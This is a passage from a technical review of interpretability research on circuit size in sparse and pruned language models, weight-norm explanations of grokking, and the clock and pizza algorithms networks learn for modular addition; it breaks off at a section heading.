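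Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which a piece of Python code has two possible continuations, such as one closing bracket or two. For each task, they ran a second round of training to choose which nodes to keep, reducing both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. Discarded nodes were held at their average values. The team usually compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% on the right token.

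The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is relative to a dense model that predicts code equally well in general, and it holds across a range of target losses. Allowing fewer non-zero weights in a model of fixed width gives smaller circuits but a worse model. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant gives smaller circuits and a better model, but specifying which weights are non-zero then takes more bits, and a count of edges doesn't include them.

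Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, whose circuits have fewer parts, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units are inefficient when the weights are scattered thinly through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

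Some of the circuits predict mistakes that the full model makes, which is good evidence that the model uses them. The circuit for closing brackets averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and the unpruned model does. It also closes a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contains an unmatched open bracket, as the circuit predicts.

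This circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges partly because the researchers simplified it. In the model, a later attention layer amplifies the bracket signal. Gao and colleagues removed that layer's contribution and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate, after checking that the two were nearly proportional. The edit seems harmless for explaining the algorithm, but the model uses more parts for this task than the diagram shows.

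### Circuits that pruning can invent

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated this work in 2026 with small models trained on simple stories. Most of the size result held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of the indirect-object task. For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher found problems when comparing their behavior with that of the full models.

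In the pronoun task, the model must choose "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task at a similar loss. The threefold difference is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

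Nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was pruned away. One node responded negatively to women's names in the pruned model but positively to men's names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

In one pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attends specifically to the name, while the pruned version attends equally to all the words. The pruned version still works because the few signals it retains are strong only at names. The circuit is smaller than the model's mechanism because it omits this selective attention.

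Another experiment tested whether the circuits behave like the model on new inputs. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the answer is "him", which refers to Leo. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name or the one opposite to the gender of the second. If both people are women, the first rule correctly gives "her", but the second gives "him".

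The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs. They were small and accurate on the prompts used for pruning, but they followed a rule that the full model did not mainly rely on.

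Two settings made circuits smaller without changing the model. The first was the value given to removed nodes. The replication set them to zero (zero ablation), which usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. This is probably because nodes held at their average still add a constant signal that the circuit has to counteract. The researcher suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with roughly 100 nodes for the pronoun task instead of 10.

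The second setting is whether layer normalisation, the rescaling step that also accounts for some self-repair, recomputes its scale after pruning. In the earlier example, rescaling turns activity of (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the 3 favours the right answer and comes from ten nodes that supply 0.3 each. If pruning keeps one of those nodes and zeroes everything else, rescaling turns its 0.3 into 1, which favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model's 0.6. If the scale stays frozen at the whole model's value of 5, the same node contributes only 0.06.

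Freezing the scale made the circuits much larger at a given loss but didn't reliably make them more faithful. With the scale frozen, circuits from the larger of two models generalised better to same-gender pairs, but those from the smaller model generalised worse. Gao and colleagues' own procedure also rescales and shifts the final logits after pruning to fit the task, which may help small circuits reach the target. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

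Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter standard, under which one could replace an irrelevant node's activity with any value it takes on ordinary text without harming performance. They defended replacing it with its average instead, arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning tries many ablations and keeps the ones that leave performance high, so it can find the rare ones that help.

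One remedy is to ablate subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or to make the circuit fail, instead of ablating them all together. If those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should work whichever of them are present. A circuit that relies on effects that happen to cancel will fail this test.

The replication is a criticism of the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. It also doesn't refute the 16-fold ratio, since Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse and dense models in the same way. The comparison would have to be repeated with a stricter pruning method to see how much of the ratio remains.

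### Training a behaviour into fewer edges

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and modifies it until one chosen behaviour needs fewer edges. Each round removes the edges with the lowest estimated importance, up to 30% of those remaining. It then keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. The procedure undoes a cut if accuracy on the task falls more than 0.05 below that of the full graph, or if the adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rises by more than 5%.

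The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one found by a leading search that does not change the weights, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the condensing method's search without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. The reduction therefore comes mostly from changing the model.

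This shows that the task didn't require as many edges as the original model's circuits had. After a fairly small adjustment, the model produced the same behaviour with far fewer. Ordinary training doesn't penalise the number of edges, so there was little reason to expect it to find the smallest circuit.

The original model may not have been using the small circuit. On the indirect-object task, the condensed version of GPT-2 needed 24 heads, 17 of which are in the published circuit. At matched accuracy, the circuit found by searching the unmodified model needed 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 published ones. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, since it had lost some components, such as three of the eight backup name movers.

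There is good evidence that the condensed circuits are related to the larger circuits in the unmodified models. The larger circuits typically contained every edge of the condensed ones, and the condensed circuits chose the same answer as the unmodified models on a median of 96.5% of examples.

The S-inhibition heads carry the information about the repeated name, so replacing this information with that from another prompt should flip the answer. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. A plausible explanation is that the unmodified model has other routes to the answer, which condensation weakened or cut off.

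The edge count also leaves out the adapter's weights and any extra work the surviving heads and blocks now do. The models became somewhat worse at other text, too. Their perplexity on Wikipedia articles that the procedure never used rose by a median of 9%.

Very small circuits can be tested exhaustively, which is impossible for large ones. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 circuits that had at most 13 edges, and 11 of them had no smaller subset that still worked. Of the other eight, seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and in the eighth the procedure had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. The 11 circuits are therefore subset-minimal in the adapted models, but a smaller set of edges from outside the circuit might also work.

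### When a count describes the model

The number of parts in a circuit is better evidence when compared across models than on its own. If two models are searched with the same method, graph, ablation and target, a difference in circuit size probably reflects a difference between the models. Senthil Kumar ran an identical frozen-weight search on the original and adapted models. After condensation for the indirect-object task, the circuit for that task was 16 times smaller, while the circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. The search could still suit one model better than the other, but that wouldn't easily explain why only the targeted behaviour's circuit shrank.

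For a single model, the number of parts in a circuit mostly reflects how the analysis was done, unless other evidence ties it to the mechanism. A matching lower bound would be such evidence, but it is out of reach for most language models. Without one, the circuit should keep working under several kinds of ablation and predict the full model's answers, including its mistakes, on inputs not used in the search. The same search should also need many more parts for a nonsense task. The bracket circuit meets the prediction condition well, but the pronoun circuits that chose the opposite of the second name fail it, even though they are as small as a faithful circuit might be.

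## How much weight a circuit needs for its output

Counting edges treats a connection with weight 0.01 the same as one with weight 10. Parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, accounts for this difference in size. It is also the resource that training is most likely to keep low, because weight decay penalises it directly.

Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. The logits have to be the same because any circuit gives larger logits when its weights grow. In a network of k layers with ReLU units and no added constants, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, so doubling the weights of a two-layer circuit doubles its norm and quadruples its logits. The ratio of logits to norm, which *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) uses to summarise the idea, would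 double even though only the scale of the output has changed. Varma and colleagues avoid this by scaling all the circuits to the same average logit before comparing their norms.

The size of a logit is still an imperfect measure of output. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in some of their own measurements, which track the correct logit but not its margin over the others.

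### Why weight decay favours the cheaper circuit

With weight decay, training minimises

cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability, and α sets the strength of the weight decay penalty. Once every training answer is correct, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy further. This pushes the weights to grow, and the penalty counteracts that growth.

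Suppose several circuits produce identical logits on the training data, and the network adds their outputs after scaling each one by some amount w. Scaling a circuit's output by w means scaling its weights by w^(1/k), so a circuit of norm P then has norm w^(1/k)P. If the circuits use separate weights, their squared norms add. Because the circuits are interchangeable on these data, the cross-entropy depends only on their total output. We then need to find how to divide a given total among the circuits to minimize the penalty.

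Take two circuits with norms 1 and 2 and a total output of 1, and let w be the cheaper circuit's share.

- For k = 1, the sum of squared norms is w² + 4(1 − w)². It is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. The cheaper circuit alone would cost 1 and the other alone would cost 4, so the best solution is an 80/20 mixture.
- For k = 2, the sum is w + 4(1 − w), or 4 − 3w. It is smallest at w = 1, so the cheaper circuit supplies everything.

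The difference comes from how the required weight grows with output. With k = 1, the weight a circuit needs rises with the square of its output, so the less efficient circuit can supply a small amount of output with almost no weight. With k = 2, each unit of output takes 1 unit of weight in one circuit and 4 in the other. Above k = 2, the more output a circuit already supplies, the less weight it needs to supply more, and the best solution again uses only one circuit.

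Increasing the strength of the decay, α, lowers the total output but doesn't change either split. This holds only under the model's assumptions. Real circuits often share weights, and then their squared norms don't simply add.

### Three ingredients of grokking

Grokking is a jump in a network's performance on unseen data long after the network has fitted its training data. Varma and colleagues explain it by the presence of two circuits, one that generalises and one that only memorises. The generalising circuit is more efficient, but training builds it more slowly, so the memorising circuit dominates early on, when training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is poor. As the generalising circuit develops, training can reduce the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one, and test accuracy rises.

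They used a small simulation to check that these ingredients are enough. The two circuits were fixed lookup tables, and training adjusted only how strongly each contributed. With norms of 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one, the general circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the other, while the total norm fell. When they raised the general circuit's norm to 4, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay.

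The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but it assumes that the general circuit needs less weight norm for the same output. Varma and colleagues explain this difference by the amount of training data. A general circuit already gives the right answer on a new example, so it doesn't need to change, whereas a memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example and needs more norm to fit more of them.

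As a crude illustration, suppose that memorising each example adds 1 to the squared norm, and that the general circuit has a norm of 15 however many examples there are. Memorising 100 examples then takes a norm of 10, which is less than the general circuit's, and memorising 400 takes a norm of 20, which is more. The two norms are equal at 225 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. It depends only on the relative norms of the circuits, so changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move it.

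### Four tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

To measure how much weight norm memorising needs, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. For the general solution, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those with more than 95% of their logit norm in the trigonometric subspace, the pattern of logits that the known trigonometric algorithm for this task produces. To produce a given logit, the memorising networks needed more weight norm as the dataset grew, while the general networks needed about the same amount at every dataset size, as predicted.

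Random labels may overstate how much weight a network needs to memorise the real task. Since a + b equals b + a, the network can memorise both orders of a pair together, but with random labels it has to memorise each order separately.

Norms also varied a lot between random seeds, which set a network's initial weights. Memorising networks covered a much wider range of norms than general ones, and the most efficient were more efficient than some general networks. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which of an algorithm's possible circuits a network learns. One network's norm therefore may not be typical of the algorithm it runs.

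The second test was to make a network lose a general solution. The researchers trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this **ungrokking**. The second stage contained no new examples, so the loss can't come from the interference that often makes networks forget old skills when they train on new material.

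In a third test, they repeated the ungrokking experiment with different strengths of weight decay. Accuracy varied with subset size in almost the same way at each strength, as the theory predicts. They found the same result on most of the nine other tasks they tried.

In the last test, Varma and colleagues looked for **semi-grokking**, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, which might occur when the two circuits need about the same parameter norm to produce the same output. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, and many others passed through it. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy stayed around 55% for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory is consistent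 with either a mixture of the two circuits or only one of them. As Varma and colleagues acknowledge, finding no semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

Varma and colleagues also found that the critical size depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already grokked stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. If the threshold depended only on the circuits that need the least weight for their output, it would be the same in both cases. Training from scratch evidently doesn't always find those circuits, and Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Still, some kind of threshold does seem to recur. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures one in the share of the data that a network of 12,000 parameters is trained on, and likens it to theirs.

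Their account doesn't explain why general circuits develop slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. It also covers only one resource, although circuits may interfere with one another or run out of room within a layer.

### Grokking without weight decay

The paper describes its reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation. Other researchers had already observed grokking without weight decay, though grokking was slower and often harder to produce. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reported that a plain layered network without weight decay grokked while its norm kept rising, then stopped generalising late in training. With a small amount of decay, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy held steady.

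Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that such results show networks can generalise without a falling norm. They trained a teacher network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained student networks on addition modulo 107, partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. Without weight decay, the students generalised while their norms rose, even when trained on only 20% of the possible pairs.

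However, the students had help from a teacher network that already contained a general solution. Without the teacher, networks trained on 30% of the pairs grokked within 15,000 iterations with weight decay but not without it. The experiment shows that a network can reach a general solution without weight decay, but it gives little evidence about what would have selected that solution without the teacher.

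The students also may not have been below the critical dataset size. Twenty percent of the pairs is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the runs in which Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking. Many of their runs took millions of passes through the data, while Singh and colleagues stopped after 30,000 iterations, so the threshold Singh and colleagues inferred may partly reflect the length of training.

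The weight norm can rise even if the circuit is efficient. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing whichever circuit the network uses, because larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Efficiency depends on the norm a circuit needs to produce logits of a given size, which can't be inferred from a rising total norm.

Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty. They cite Lyu and Li, among others, on this implicit regularisation. In networks where scaling the weights only scales the output, gradient descent tends to increase the margin relative to the weight norm.

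The earlier example shows why implicit regularisation could have the same effect as weight decay. With k = 1, suppose the sum of squared norms is fixed at 0.8 and the aim is to maximise output. The more efficient circuit alone gives about 0.89 and the less efficient one alone about 0.45. The best division is again 80/20, which gives 1. Minimising norm for a given output therefore leads to the same mixture as maximising output for a given norm. If implicit regularisation and weight decay do have the same effect, grokking should be slower without decay but still possible, which fits the observations. As Varma and colleagues say, this remains speculation for grokking itself, since the existence of a best solution does not show that training reaches it.

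### Other penalties, other cheapest circuits

Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. Some runs penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which favours few non-zero weights. Others penalised the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. Each penalty led to grokking, and weaker penalties led to longer delays. When the penalty was on absolute weights, the ordinary parameter norm rose even as the network generalised.

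The two measures can differ on which circuit uses less weight. Suppose one circuit has a single weight of 2 and another has four weights of 0.75. The sum of absolute weights is 2 for the first circuit and 3 for the second, but the Euclidean norm is 2 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

These results are evidence against the usual norm being the universal cause of grokking, but they fit the broader idea that training favours solutions with a low penalty. Varma and colleagues' theorem already covers the absolute-weight penalty. In the example with k = 1, the penalty becomes w + 2(1 − w), so the circuit that needs less weight now produces all of the output instead of 80%.

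### Holding the norm fixed

If a falling weight norm causes grokking, preventing the fall should prevent grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this on addition modulo 59 in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They let networks memorise their training data, then rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the total norm constant. Without this rescaling, the networks grokked at a norm of about 54.6.

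| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every weight norm, but took far longer at high ones. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect. No network held at a norm of 71.0 had grokked after 20,000 steps, so stopping the experiment then would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking.

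*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks of the same width grokked at similar weight norms, near the bottom of a long decline, and took this as support for a threshold. The experiment with fixed norms suggests that freely trained networks happen to have these norms when they generalise, but that generalising doesn't require them.

The efficiency account is consistent with generalisation at a fixed weight norm, because one circuit can still gain weight as another loses it. But it doesn't predict how steeply the delay in generalisation grows. Truong and colleagues found that the delay rose roughly exponentially over most of the range, but they don't derive the rate from theory either.

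*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers a rival explanation for the effect of the norm. It attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the weights. Smaller weights make the same update proportionally larger, so weight decay could speed up learning without selecting for circuits that need less weight for their output. In the paper's experiments, raising the effective learning rate triggered grokking at chosen moments. The paper also points out that causation could run the other way, with a general solution allowing the norm to fall.

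The relative size of the updates probably can't account for all of the slowdown Truong and colleagues measured. Increasing the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 makes each update about 1.5 times smaller relative to the weights, yet the delay grew about 19-fold. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

The results of experiments without weight decay also depend on how long they run. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that almost none of the networks grokked within the allotted training when the decay strength was well below about 0.016, an estimate based on 210 runs. At higher strengths, more decay meant earlier grokking, up to a point. This is compatible with the finding that decay strength doesn't affect ungrokking, because Verma measured which networks generalised in a limited time, while Varma and colleagues measured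 the networks' final state.

### Removing weight decay after grokking

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, asked whether a network still needs weight decay once it has generalised. Xu trained small transformers on 50 sequences of balanced parentheses to report how deeply nested each position is, and tested them on 5,000 other sequences. Xu then took a network that had grokked at a decay strength of 1 and continued training it at four different strengths.

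| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 |

When weight decay was removed after grokking, the norm was more than 2.5 times as large as with unchanged decay, but accuracy was only 0.009 lower. Xu concludes that weight decay compresses the network after grokking and does not drive generalisation. The claim about generalisation is too strong, because none of the runs that lacked weight decay from the start grokked. In this set-up, weight decay helped the network reach the general solution but wasn't needed to keep it.

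The efficiency account doesn't predict a return to memorising here, because the general circuit already fits the training data and removing the penalty doesn't favour a replacement that needs more weight. In the ungrokking experiments, by contrast, the smaller dataset had reduced the weight needed for memorising.

The result shows that a network's total norm only loosely reflects what its algorithm needs. If a total norm of 15.3 is enough for an accuracy of 0.98, most of the 40.4 may be unnecessary, although some of it may have gone into larger logits. The implementation also changed. Without decay, a linear readout from an inner layer recovered the nesting depth much more accurately, and attention became less uniform. Xu describes the algorithm as preserved, which is plausible, but the accuracy alone doesn't establish it.

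### Selecting a solution or keeping an error alive

Recent theory offers at least two ways in which weight decay could cause late generalisation. One is close to the efficiency account. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates it with a two-weight model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Training quickly moves the weights from −1 and 1 to about 0 and 2, which fit the example but give 10 for 3 + 5.

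Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example equally well. Weight decay then slowly moves the model along this line of solutions to the one with the smallest norm, where both weights are 1. The norm falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the model now adds correctly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same two stages for a broader class of models in the limit of very weak decay. Training first fits the data, then slowly reduces the norm while still fitting the data.

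The example also shows that a small norm doesn't guarantee generalisation. If the intended rule had been to double the second number, weights of 0 and 2 would have been right, and weight decay would have pulled the model away from them. The implicit push towards larger margins wouldn't help with this model either, because it trains on squared error, which larger outputs no longer reduce once the prediction is exact.

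*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different role for weight decay in networks trained on squared error. Weight decay keeps such a network from fitting its training data exactly, and the remaining error is proportionally largest in the parts of the task that the network's current features represent poorly. Training on that error improves the features until the network answers unseen examples correctly. In this theory, weight decay matters because it leaves some error to train on, whether or not there is another circuit that could produce the same output with less weight.

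They predict that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the decay strength, and they observed this relation in a grid of more than 7,000 networks. But Notsawo and colleagues derive the same relation for a general penalty, and Pracher and colleagues note that it also occurs in models whose features never change. We therefore can't tell from the timing which mechanism is responsible.

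### Where the efficiency account still holds

Ungrokking is the best remaining evidence that training selects circuits for their efficiency. Varma and colleagues changed the amount of training data, which changed which of the two solutions needed less weight for the same output, and the network moved to that solution. A faster effective learning rate doesn't by itself explain why a working general solution disappears, or why this happens below nearly the same dataset size at different strengths of weight decay. Pracher and colleagues' theory of leftover errors might explain ungrokking with further work, but they designed it to explain how general features grow.

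The stronger claims have less support. Grokking requires neither explicit weight decay nor a fall in the total norm. Implicit regularisation could explain how training favours efficient circuits without decay, but a direct test would need to compare norms at equal logits in networks trained without it. Running the ungrokking experiment without weight decay would also help, because implicit regularisation should still favour memorising on a small enough dataset, though perhaps very slowly.

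Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on tasks with an exact rule, and one of the better-known examples outside that setting now looks doubtful. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a reported case of grokking on images of handwritten digits. It attributes the delay in generalization to an unusual training recipe that made the network's internal representations worse early in training.

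This definition is hard to apply to language models. Producing text requires grammar, spelling, arithmetic and much else at once, so no single circuit fits all the training data, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is less well defined for these models. Most language models also rescale their internal activity between layers. If a rescaling step directly follows a set of weights, dividing those weights by 10 cuts their norm tenfold and leaves the logits essentially unchanged. By the simple definition, the circuit is then much more efficient, even though what it computes hasn't changed.

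Truong and colleagues saw the effect of this in a small attention model. With rescaling, the total norm at which the model grokked varied with the training conditions, but the norm of the final matrix, which sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the delay before grokking only modestly. Without rescaling, the total norm again had a strong effect. A comparison of circuits by norm in a model like GPT-2 would therefore have to ignore changes in scale that the next layer cancels.

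## Modular addition, cheap by one measure and costly by another

Many of the grokking experiments used addition modulo a prime, and researchers understand the algorithm networks learn for this task in more detail than almost any other. They can therefore compare the number of parts in the mechanism with the total size of the weights it needs. These two measures can move in opposite directions, since shrinking a network's weights after it has learned the task can leave it with more parts.

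### Adding numbers on circles

Adding hours on a clock face is addition modulo 12. Nine o'clock sits at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, or one full turn and 60°, so the answer is two o'clock. A network can add modulo 113 in the same way if it places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle. It can also use a different spacing, in which the number a sits f × a/113 of a turn from the start. Counting up to 113 then goes round the circle f times, and f is called the frequency. Frequencies f and 113 − f differ only in direction, which leaves 56 distinct ones.

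Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer does this on several circles at once. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, with weight decay and without the rescaling between layers that makes norms hard to compare. With w standing for 2πf/113, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table of learned numbers for each input, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies, and does the same for b.
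2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products. For example, cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) equals cos(w(a + b)), and a similar formula gives sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This takes only a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.
4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies. At the right answer every cosine is 1, and at other answers they partly cancel.

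The network they studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from its neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of a cosine and a sine at each of these frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their norm. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and ablating all the others slightly improved it. This is good evidence that the network uses the algorithm and doesn't merely contain it.

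Even so, the network isn't minimal. Its embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts hardly use, and two of its four attention heads mainly make the embeddings larger.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers now call this algorithm the clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) introduced a variant called the pizza. As McCracken and colleagues describe them, the clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the pizza averages their positions on the circle.

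For two points at 40° and 80° on a circle of radius 1, the clock algorithm adds the angles to get 120°. The pizza algorithm averages the points, which gives a point at 60°, 0.94 from the centre, and a later layer has to double the angle to recover the sum. If the points are at 0° and 170° instead, their average is only 0.09 from the centre. This makes the signal weak, so the pizza algorithm does badly on pairs that are almost opposite each other.

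A second frequency can fix this. Two numbers that differ by 56 are almost opposite at frequency 1 but almost coincide at frequency 2.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the clock has to multiply parts of the two embeddings, which attention can do, while the pizza's first step only adds them. The pizza works even if the attention heads give every input the same fixed weight, but the later neurons then have to do more computation, so neither version is simply more efficient than the other.

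One way to tell a clock from a pizza is to measure how much the correct logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b. In a pizza, that difference largely determines the strength of the signal, so the logit varies little among those pairs. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), this measure was 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network in the original study. A good fit to either version's formulas isn't enough to distinguish them, because those formulas also explain 81% of the variance in an artificial example of the other version.

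McCracken and colleagues see a single algorithm behind both versions, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, many whole numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

A neuron with a cosine response can supply this kind of clue. With modulus 66, a cosine at frequency 11 peaks equally at every multiple of 6, so a strong response means that the number is divisible by 6. With modulus 67, the response at the same frequency is still strong at 0, 6 and 12, but it falls slightly at each step. The neuron therefore responds about equally to a set of numbers. Several such sets, from different frequencies, overlap most strongly at the right answer.

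To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to neurons with fitted sine waves in networks with one to four layers. The networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings. Plain layered networks needed only separate waves in a and b, while deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer. We can't tell from the shared description how much computation a particular version needs, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

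### Why one frequency is barely enough

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer when the modulus is prime, because cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches 1 only there. But when the modulus is 113, the highest-scoring wrong answers reach 0.9985, so the margin is about 0.0015. The margin is the same at every frequency, and only the wrong answers that come this close change. At frequency 14 they are 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, a full turn. At frequency 41 they are 11 away.

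Combining frequencies widens the margin between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's. If the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network all have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away, scores about 2.59. The margin is 2.41, so using five frequencies instead of one makes it roughly 1,560 times as large.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute modular addition using any non-zero frequencies, even just one, if the layer is wide enough. In the proof, the neurons have random phases (their waves start at random points on the circle), so unwanted terms average out as neurons are added. A network that uses fewer frequencies therefore doesn't necessarily need fewer neurons.

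McCracken and colleagues found that trained networks sometimes use a single frequency, but rarely, and at the edge of the range of training settings they tried. They attribute this rarity to the poor margin.

### A logarithmic number of frequencies

How many frequencies give a reasonable margin? McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m equally strong cosines with frequencies chosen at random. For modulus n, they show that the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ whenever

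m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here δ sets the margin required per frequency. For n = 113 and ρ = 0.5, the second term in the numerator is zero and the first is about 9.45.

- With δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.86, so 4 frequencies are enough. The margin then exceeds 0.4.
- With δ = 0.5, it is 11.28, so 12 are enough. The margin then exceeds 6.

Four and twelve frequencies are sufficient under this model, but a network may need fewer. For example, the five frequencies above have a margin of 0.48 per frequency, for which the formula gives 11 frequencies. The proof is also heuristic, because it replaces each cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak.

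The formula's main prediction is that the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus. At δ = 0.1, multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two frequencies, though ten times as many are available. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks on moduli up to several thousand, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies very well.

McCracken and colleagues report that the networks Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to eight frequencies. This fits the theorem, but many other numbers would too, because the number the theorem gives depends heavily on δ and ρ. Setting δ to about 0.156 and ρ to 0.5 reduces the condition to m > ln n, so m must be at least 5 for n = 113. McCracken and colleagues mention this case and acknowledge that it isn't clear which values best describe a real network.

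The growth experiment is a stronger test, but McCracken and colleagues changed more than the modulus. In the transformers, for example, they reduced weight decay from 0.0001 at modulus 113 to 0.000006 at modulus 4,013. If weight decay affects how many frequencies a network uses, some of the trend may come from that reduction.

### The largest margin uses every frequency

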